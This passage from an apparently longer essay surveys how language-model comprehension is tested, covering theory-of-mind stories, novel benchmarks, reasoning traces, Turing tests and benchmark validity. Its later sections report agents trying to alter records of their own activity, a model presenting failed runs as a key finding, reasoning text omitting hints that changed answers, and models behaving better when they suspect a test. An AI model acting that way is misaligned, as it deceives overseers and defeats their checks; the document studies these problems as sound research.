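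The wrong answer is also defensible. Someone who comes home for a flower might walk towards the chest out of habit before noticing the suitcase. There were only four items of this type, with no human scores for comparison, and people had failed on half of the changes in the 2024 study. These results show that the models of 2025 repeated a particular mistake, but not that they understood such stories less well than people do.

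Test designers have since continued to widen the range of stories. *CogToM*, a collection published in January 2026, includes tasks in which a model has to work out what someone in a different position would perceive. Another task, inspired by the parable of the blind men and the elephant, tests whether the model recognises that relying on one sense can lead to a wrong idea of an object. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook-style survey from October 2026, the leading models matched people on many theory-of-mind tests, but simple changes to a test could still cause them to fail.

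The evidence mostly supports the performance claim. The models of 2025 could already handle most of Ullman's changes, and in 2026 the leading models can answer questions about false beliefs in ordinary short stories about as well as people. The claim that they do so reliably, however the story is told, has not held up.

### Matching people's answers or their methods

Some of this dispute was about what the test was supposed to show. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, pointed out that researchers who credited models with theory of mind usually meant that the models gave the same answers as people, while those who denied it usually meant that the models didn't arrive at the answers in the same way. Both could be right, because the first group was making a performance claim and the second a process claim. The same difference had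 divided SAM's builders from their critics.

Hu and colleagues illustrated the point with a test of self-recognition. Researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this wouldn't mean that it recognised itself or that the test was useless for animals.

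By the same reasoning, Ullman had argued in 2023 that even a model that passed every variation might not have a theory of mind. We have reasons apart from test scores to think that children work out beliefs in roughly the way adults do, but we have no such reasons for a language model. On Ullman's view, no set of story questions could settle whether a model has a theory of mind, so a claim about how the model reaches its answers needs evidence from inside it.

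*Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2024 study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal numbers. The classifiers could separately identify what the character believed and what was true. The models therefore contained both pieces of information, which a program using only the rule about labels would not need. But a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use in answering, so this doesn't show that the models reasoned from one to the other.

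A larger comparison suggests that the ability grows gradually. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues tested 41 models that anyone can download and found that larger models responded more to what a story implied about a character's knowledge. Patterns in language alone didn't fully account for how people respond to the same stories.

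Answering a question about what someone believes is also easier than using the answer to decide what to do. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 could track what people in a social situation believed but had difficulty working out what to do in response. The survey of October 2026 still lists this as a weakness. It matters less for reading than for other uses of language models, since a reader only has to explain what Sally does, not help her find the marble.

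### Novels the models already knew

A false-belief story takes a few seconds to write, so researchers can easily produce one that no model has seen. A novel takes much longer, and famous novels are widely available online. A language model can explain why Elizabeth Bennet first refuses Mr Darcy without being given the text of *Pride and Prejudice*, because its training data contain the novel and many essays about it. This overlap between training data and test material is called *contamination*, and it makes a well-known novel a poor test of reading.

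*Speak, Memory* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised novels. The researchers removed a character's name from short passages and asked the models to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so a reader who didn't know the book would have almost no chance of guessing correctly. GPT-4 could supply the missing name for many passages from well-known books, including some still in copyright. It did best on books whose text appears often on the web. The models also did better at other tasks when the passages came from books they had memorised, so contamination would make a reading test overstate their ability.

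Partial-input tests had exposed faults in the questions. Here, even if the questions are good, the model can answer them without being given the story because the story was already in its training data.

Changing the names in a novel isn't enough to stop a language model from recognising it. One test of long documents changed the names of the main characters and places in published novels. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, given extracts from these altered novels, recognised the original books and identified which names had changed.

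### A thousand pairs of claims

Karpinska and colleagues also wanted to test the claim that models could use very long texts. During the previous year, companies had greatly increased the amount of text their models could take in at once, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could process millions of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To show that a model could use so much text, researchers commonly hid one sentence in a long document and asked the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo did this without a mistake in documents of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, but finding one sentence is much easier than following a plot.

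Their own test, NoCha, uses books that the models were unlikely to have been trained on. The researchers found 23 people who had already read novels, for pleasure or otherwise, and asked them to write claims about the books. Of the 67 books, 63 came out in 2023 or 2024, and the other four were classics. The books averaged about 98,500 words.

The readers wrote the claims in pairs, one true and one false, about the same point in the story. An example on NoCha's website comes from Robert Jackson Bennett's fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, Nusis can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, despite her professional skills, and in the false one, her skills let her work it out. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the "key" is actually a cure for a poison. To judge the claims, a model has to connect Nusis's failure in one part of the book with the revelation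 about the key in another.

A model reads the whole book and judges each claim in a pair without seeing the other. It gets credit only if it accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. Guessing therefore succeeds on 25% of pairs, and a model that calls every claim true scores 0%, even though it judges half the claims correctly. Searle's two hamburger stories work in the same way.

Other people who had read six of the books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the original readers on 148, or 97.4%. This is a score for single claims. If people's errors were independent, they would get both claims right in about

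0.974² = 0.95,

or 95% of pairs. The best model in June 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8%. All the models that anyone could download scored below 25%. They could do worse than guessing because they often gave the same answer to both claims in a pair.

### What kind of reading failed

The researchers asked readers how much of a book someone would need to judge each of 121 of the pairs. One or two sentences were enough for about 12% of them, 40% needed a longer passage, and 48% needed information from across the book. On average, the commercial models correctly judged 59.8% of the pairs that depended on a sentence or two and 41.6% of those that depended on the whole book.

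The models were therefore weakest at combining distant parts of a story, which had also been the hardest part of the task for the systems of 1991. But even the 59.8% on questions about single sentences was poor, given that models could find a hidden sentence almost every time. Karpinska and colleagues noted that a hidden sentence stands out because it has nothing to do with the text around it. In a novel, a sentence about a character resembles hundreds of others.

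The models also did worse on fantasy and science fiction with elaborate invented worlds. General knowledge helps less with such books and can be misleading, because the author decides what a key or a portal does. The models had to explain their answers, and the explanations were often inaccurate even when the answers were right. Some correct answers were evidently lucky, and scoring by pairs removes only part of that luck.

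The researchers also tested GPT-4o with extracts instead of the whole book. A simple search program chose the passages that shared the most significant words with the claim, much as Deep Read had chosen sentences in 1999. With five passages of about 285 words each, GPT-4o scored 28.2%, barely above chance. With 50 passages it scored 49.7%. On the pairs that all the commercial models had attempted, it scored 51.0% with 50 passages and 58.2% with the whole book.

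GPT-4o scored about seven percentage points higher when it read the whole book than when it read 50 well-chosen extracts. This is evidence that it used some information from the rest of the book, but most of its score didn't depend on that information.

### Coverage returns as length

The scores from 2024 also don't cover every pair for every model, a problem DeJong would have recognized. Many of the novels were longer than the 128,000 tokens GPT-4o could take in, so it attempted only 617 of the 1,001 pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could take in 200,000 and attempted 937. Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in every book, but it refused about half of the requests, probably because of copyright.

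| System, June 2024 | Pairs attempted | Right, of those attempted | Right, of all 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book | 617 | 55.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 937 | 49.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 514 | 48.1% | 24.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 937 | 41.0% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 617 | 40.2% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o, 50 extracts | 1,001 | 49.7% | 49.7% |

GPT-4o ranks first if we count only the books it could process. For someone who needed answers about all 67 books, Claude 3 Opus would have been more useful, and GPT-4o with a search program more useful still. Karpinska and colleagues made the comparison fairer by also reporting scores on the 354 pairs that every commercial model had attempted, and GPT-4o still ranked first on those.

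The same difficulty affects newer tests. *SagaScale* (2026) asks questions about full-length novels and includes 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can take in a million tokens. Each model attempted only the questions about books it could take in, so *SagaScale* warns against comparing models' scores directly. This limit on coverage is much less severe than FRUMP's, because it depends on a text's length, not its subject, and companies can relax it without writing any knowledge by hand.

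The NoCha scores of June 2024 refuted the claim that a model that can find a sentence in a novel can also follow the novel. They don't measure the models of 2026, which are several generations newer. Karpinska and colleagues have kept most of the test private so that companies can't train on it, and they planned to add new books. The test needs them because a novel from 2023 was a good unseen text in 2024, but later models may have trained on online reviews, summaries and arguments about its ending.

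### Finding mistakes in a plot

Another way to test comprehension is to put an error in a story and see whether the model detects it. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) does this with plot holes, which it defines as continuity errors. For example, a sailor who lost his left hand as a boy might later clap. Neither detail is wrong by itself, so a model has to retain the first until it reaches the second.

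The researchers used a program to introduce such errors into existing stories, and people then checked the results. This reduces the problem of contamination, because a model may have memorised the original story but not the altered one. A model that had memorised the original might still detect the change without working out why it made the story inconsistent.

The leading models of early 2025 had difficulty with the task and did worse on longer stories. Letting them reason longer didn't reliably help. Reasoning did make a clear difference in later tests on false-belief stories, though those tests used different models and tasks.

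The researchers also looked for continuity errors in text that the models wrote, and found that models introduced new errors when they summarised stories or rewrote them in a modern setting. Such mistakes are usually less absurd than the TALE-SPIN story in which gravity drowned, but nobody can trace them to a missing line in a script.

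## Names, impressions and selected evidence in current claims

When Claude misjudged where Adu would look for his flower, the best clue to the cause was a summary of the text it had produced before answering. The summary described the story as a classic false-belief task. AI companies call this kind of text "reasoning" or "thinking". If the name is accurate, researchers can read the text to find out how a model reached its answer, much as anyone with SAM's code could check whether it used a script. If not, the name is a new example of the wishful mnemonics McDermott complained about in 1976.

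### The dispute over "reasoning"

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes some text and then an answer, and if the answer is right, training makes the whole sequence more likely. This procedure typically doesn't check the text before the answer. Models trained this way do better on many tasks, which neither side of the dispute denies.

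The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model R1 had "aha" moments, in which it seemed to realise something partway through a problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) rejected this interpretation in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the only change in the model is that its text is one word longer. They cite McDermott and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens".

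Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model that writes "aha" has only added text. This point is weaker than it looks, because the added text affects everything the model writes next. A person who writes "check the sign" on scratch paper has also only added words to a page, but may solve the problem because of them. Kambhampati and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that the text can be wrong or irrelevant without making the answer worse.

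### Swapping the working

The main experiments come from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), by the same research group, which trained models to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program had solved it, and the correct path. The models learned to write a similar record before giving a path. Since the search program follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step of a model's record, which is hard to do with long, rambling English text.

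They found only a loose connection between a valid record and a correct path. They then trained other models on swapped records, pairing each maze with the record for a different maze. These models found correct paths about as often as the models trained on correct records, and sometimes more often. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. The group concluded that the models may have benefited from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of what the records meant.

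The length of the text could also mislead, because some people had taken longer text as a sign of more effort on a harder problem. The researchers gave a model trained on complex mazes an open space with no walls, which the search program would have needed almost no work to solve. The model often wrote an extremely long record and still failed.

The group got a similar result with ordinary language models. It trained them on questions with correct answers and either correct or incorrect working. The models trained on incorrect working did better.

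These results show that a model can benefit from text that makes no sense as an explanation, but not that a commercial model makes no use of what it writes. Using the content wouldn't help a model trained on the working for the wrong mazes, but it might help one trained on good explanations.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an Anthropic study cited by Kambhampati and colleagues, tested existing models more directly. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a note giving a supposed answer, and picked out the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

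### What the text is good for

Many defenders of reading this text can accept these results because they claim only that the practice is useful. In a 2025 paper, Tomek Korbak and dozens of researchers from companies and universities called it a "new and fragile opportunity" to notice when a model is about to misbehave. Kambhampati and colleagues took "fragile" as an admission that the connection between text and answer is unreliable. But an unreliable monitor can still be useful if it catches some misbehaviour that other checks would miss.

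There is also evidence that models need to write out their working to solve hard problems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes, and apparently had to write something down to solve harder ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take the student about 40 minutes, so it can do much more without leaving a written record.

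OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity, and that they still described this openly in their reasoning text. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such text can be informative, but think this may be an accident of training on human writing and so should not be relied on.

### Renaming the reasoning

McDermott's renaming test was easy to apply to SAM's script but is harder to apply to a language model. Relabeling a model's "thinking" as G0034 leaves its answers unchanged, which shows that the company's label contributes nothing to them. But the dispute is about the words in the text. Replacing those with meaningless symbols would change the model's input, so it might well change the answer, even if the model had relied only on the text being of a familiar kind.

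A useful test would therefore have to change the text's meaning but not its style. A researcher could stop Claude partway through the flower story and replace "this is a classic false belief task" with "Adu can see the suitcase from the door". If Claude then answers that Adu will look on the suitcase, the text has affected the answer. The researcher should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the flower, to check that the answer doesn't shift with any edit.

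The result could differ from problem to problem. A model may write three paragraphs about an easy question it would have answered the same way without them, but depend on every line of a long calculation. Calling the text "reasoning" would be fair for the calculation but wishful for the three paragraphs. Kambhampati and colleagues object to telling users that they can read the text as an explanation, not to research on how it helps a model.

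Their concern about users has some experimental support. In a 2026 study by members of the group, people who could not check a model's answer themselves saw it alone, with the model's intermediate text, or with a summary of that text. Those who saw the text or the summary trusted the answer more, whether or not it was correct, so they accepted more wrong answers. An earlier study by the group found that the long, meandering text from DeepSeek's R1 was the most useful for training another model, although people rated it the hardest to interpret.

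This is better evidence than Weizenbaum had about ELIZA's users, because the researchers could compare people who saw the text with people who didn't. But it concerns a narrower belief. Someone can trust an answer because the working looks careful without thinking the model understands anything, just as people trust a calculator.

### ELIZA takes a Turing test

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, tested whether people would mistake a program for a human being. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The judges were students at the university and paid participants recruited online. The programs included a version of ELIZA for comparison. The researchers told some of the models to play a rather introverted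 young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| Program | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

A judge who couldn't tell the difference would choose the program as the human half the time. The judges chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they usually thought the real person was the machine. This was a stronger test than Colby's main test of PARRY, because the judges could ask whatever they liked and compare the two sets of replies.

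ELIZA's score gives the result some support, because judges who were guessing or didn't care would have chosen ELIZA about half the time too. They rejected it in 77% of its conversations, so they could usually recognise a poor imitation.

But ELIZA also did about as well as GPT-4o, which can explain a joke, summarise a chapter and answer questions about a hamburger, all of which ELIZA can't do. A test on which the two programs do about equally well can't be measuring how well they understand language. ELIZA had also matched a language model in Jones and Bergen's earlier online experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), where judges took ELIZA for a person 22% of the time and the best version of GPT-3.5 20% of the time. Some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI system, so it had to be an uncooperative person. Its short replies also lacked the helpfulness and long-winded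 politeness that people had come to expect from chatbots.

In the 2025 test, judges mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. When they explained their choices, they mentioned style, the flow of the conversation and personality more than knowledge or logic. This fits with GPT-4.5 scoring 73% when it was told to play a character and 36% when it wasn't. The instructions gave the model a better part to play, as Weizenbaum had done by making ELIZA a psychotherapist, without teaching it anything about the world.

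Jones and Bergen described the Turing test as a measure of how humanlike a program seems, and they were right to say that two models had passed. Whether people can tell a program from a person matters for fraud and online friendships, for example. But the experiment didn't test whether GPT-4.5 understands conversation, so the result isn't proof that it does.

### Does a benchmark measure what its name says?

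Most claims about language models rest on benchmark scores. These scores don't depend on a judge's impressions, but a benchmark can also have a wishful name. A test called "reasoning" or "comprehension" may measure something narrower. For example, a program could answer most of the Story Cloze Test's questions correctly from the style of the endings.

Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to. They have worried about this for decades because they can't measure intelligence or anxiety directly, as they can height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two ways to check. A test's results should be similar to those of other tests of the same ability, and should agree less closely with those of tests of other abilities.

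Suppose three tests of story comprehension and one of arithmetic all rank a set of models in the same order. The story tests may be measuring the same thing, but it may just be general ability, or how recently a company trained each model. Agreement among the story tests therefore wouldn't justify a separate claim about stories.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) examined how well test designers had dealt with such problems. Its 29 reviewers read papers on 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how the papers defined an ability, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical methods to compare models.

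Without those methods, a small lead can be weak evidence that one model is better. If one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and another answers 76, and their errors are independent, the 4-point difference is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The second model could easily score higher on a new set of 100 questions.

The review doesn't show that the scores are wrong, or that models lack the abilities in question. A company can still use a benchmark with a badly defined subject to check whether its new model answers more of the questions than its old one. The problem arises when the company describes a higher score as an improvement in reasoning. A high score on a weak test then works much like a demonstration, even if the company didn't choose the questions.

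### Potemkin understanding

A teacher might test whether a pupil understands a rhyme scheme by asking for a definition and one or two examples. A few questions are enough because the teacher can assume that people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the same questions might not be enough for a language model, which could misunderstand in ways no person would. They named such cases after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

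In a well-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme when asked to check.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they had to recognise examples, write their own or edit existing ones. The researchers reported failure rates of 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each of the other tasks.

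These rates are easy to misread because 100% on the researchers' scale means doing no better than chance. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions is wrong half the time, so a rate of 55% means wrong answers to about 28% of the questions. That is still a lot for a model that has just given the right definition.

One objection is that people do this too. Students often recite a definition and then fail to apply it, and teachers don't conclude that these students have a nonhuman kind of understanding. The argument needs evidence that people who define a concept correctly seldom make the same mistakes afterwards, because guessing what people will get right is risky, as it is with Ullman's altered stories.

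Another possible explanation for the rhyme example is that GPT-4o produced a word before checking it, as Claude apparently did in the shoe-box story when its reasoning was turned off.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, so their percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Their point about method doesn't depend on the percentages. We know enough about people to treat a correct definition as good evidence that a person can use the concept, but researchers have to check separately whether it is good evidence for a model.

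### Rank on a benchmark and work graded by hand

One way to check is to give models the work itself and have experts grade the results. The research group Epoch AI tried this with its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results against lists of requirements they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

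Benchmarks had not separated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index. But in the same test in November, Astra met 65% of the requirements and Fable 82%, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested fully met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

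In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic test might have given it credit for meeting most of the requirements, since it ran the experiment, collected the data and wrote a report, even though its main conclusion was wrong.

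Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, it is less surprising that no model passes the rest. The results also come from one organisation's work, and another employer might rank the models differently.

Hand grading can also produce results that count against the sceptics. The Remote Labor Index has people judge whether an AI system's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. When the index first appeared, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. A later update from the Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported that Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%. Both figures are low, but the rate had risen more than sixfold.

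### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that a system will behave during a test much as it does the rest of the time. Testers had no reason to doubt this with SAM and FRUMP, because neither program contained any information about tests. The assumption is less certain for a language model, which has learned from a great deal of writing about AI, including descriptions of how researchers test it.

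AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. The test was about whether the model would behave as its developers intended, not whether it could read. Because the testers had almost no runs in which the model hadn't considered this question, they couldn't easily find out how it would behave in such runs. The figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in the other 96%, or that it always decided it was being tested.

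A small experiment on a related model suggests that the effect can be large. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to elicit a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence in the instructions described the task as part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days, used one task for this comparison and called the findings tentative.

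Using unseen text helps against contamination, but a model can still recognise an entirely new scenario as a test, perhaps because the scenario is too neat or the temptation too obvious.

The danger that a model will mislead testers by recognising a test is probably smaller for questions about stories, because suspecting a test doesn't make the model better able to answer. Recognising a test can even lower its score, as Claude's answer about the flower suggests. The danger is greater for claims about what a model will do when nobody is checking, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass.

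Researchers at AISI have tried to make their tests harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also found that the models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use. The four models included Claude Opus 4.1, which is much older than Mythos 5.2, so testers will have to test this again with each new model.
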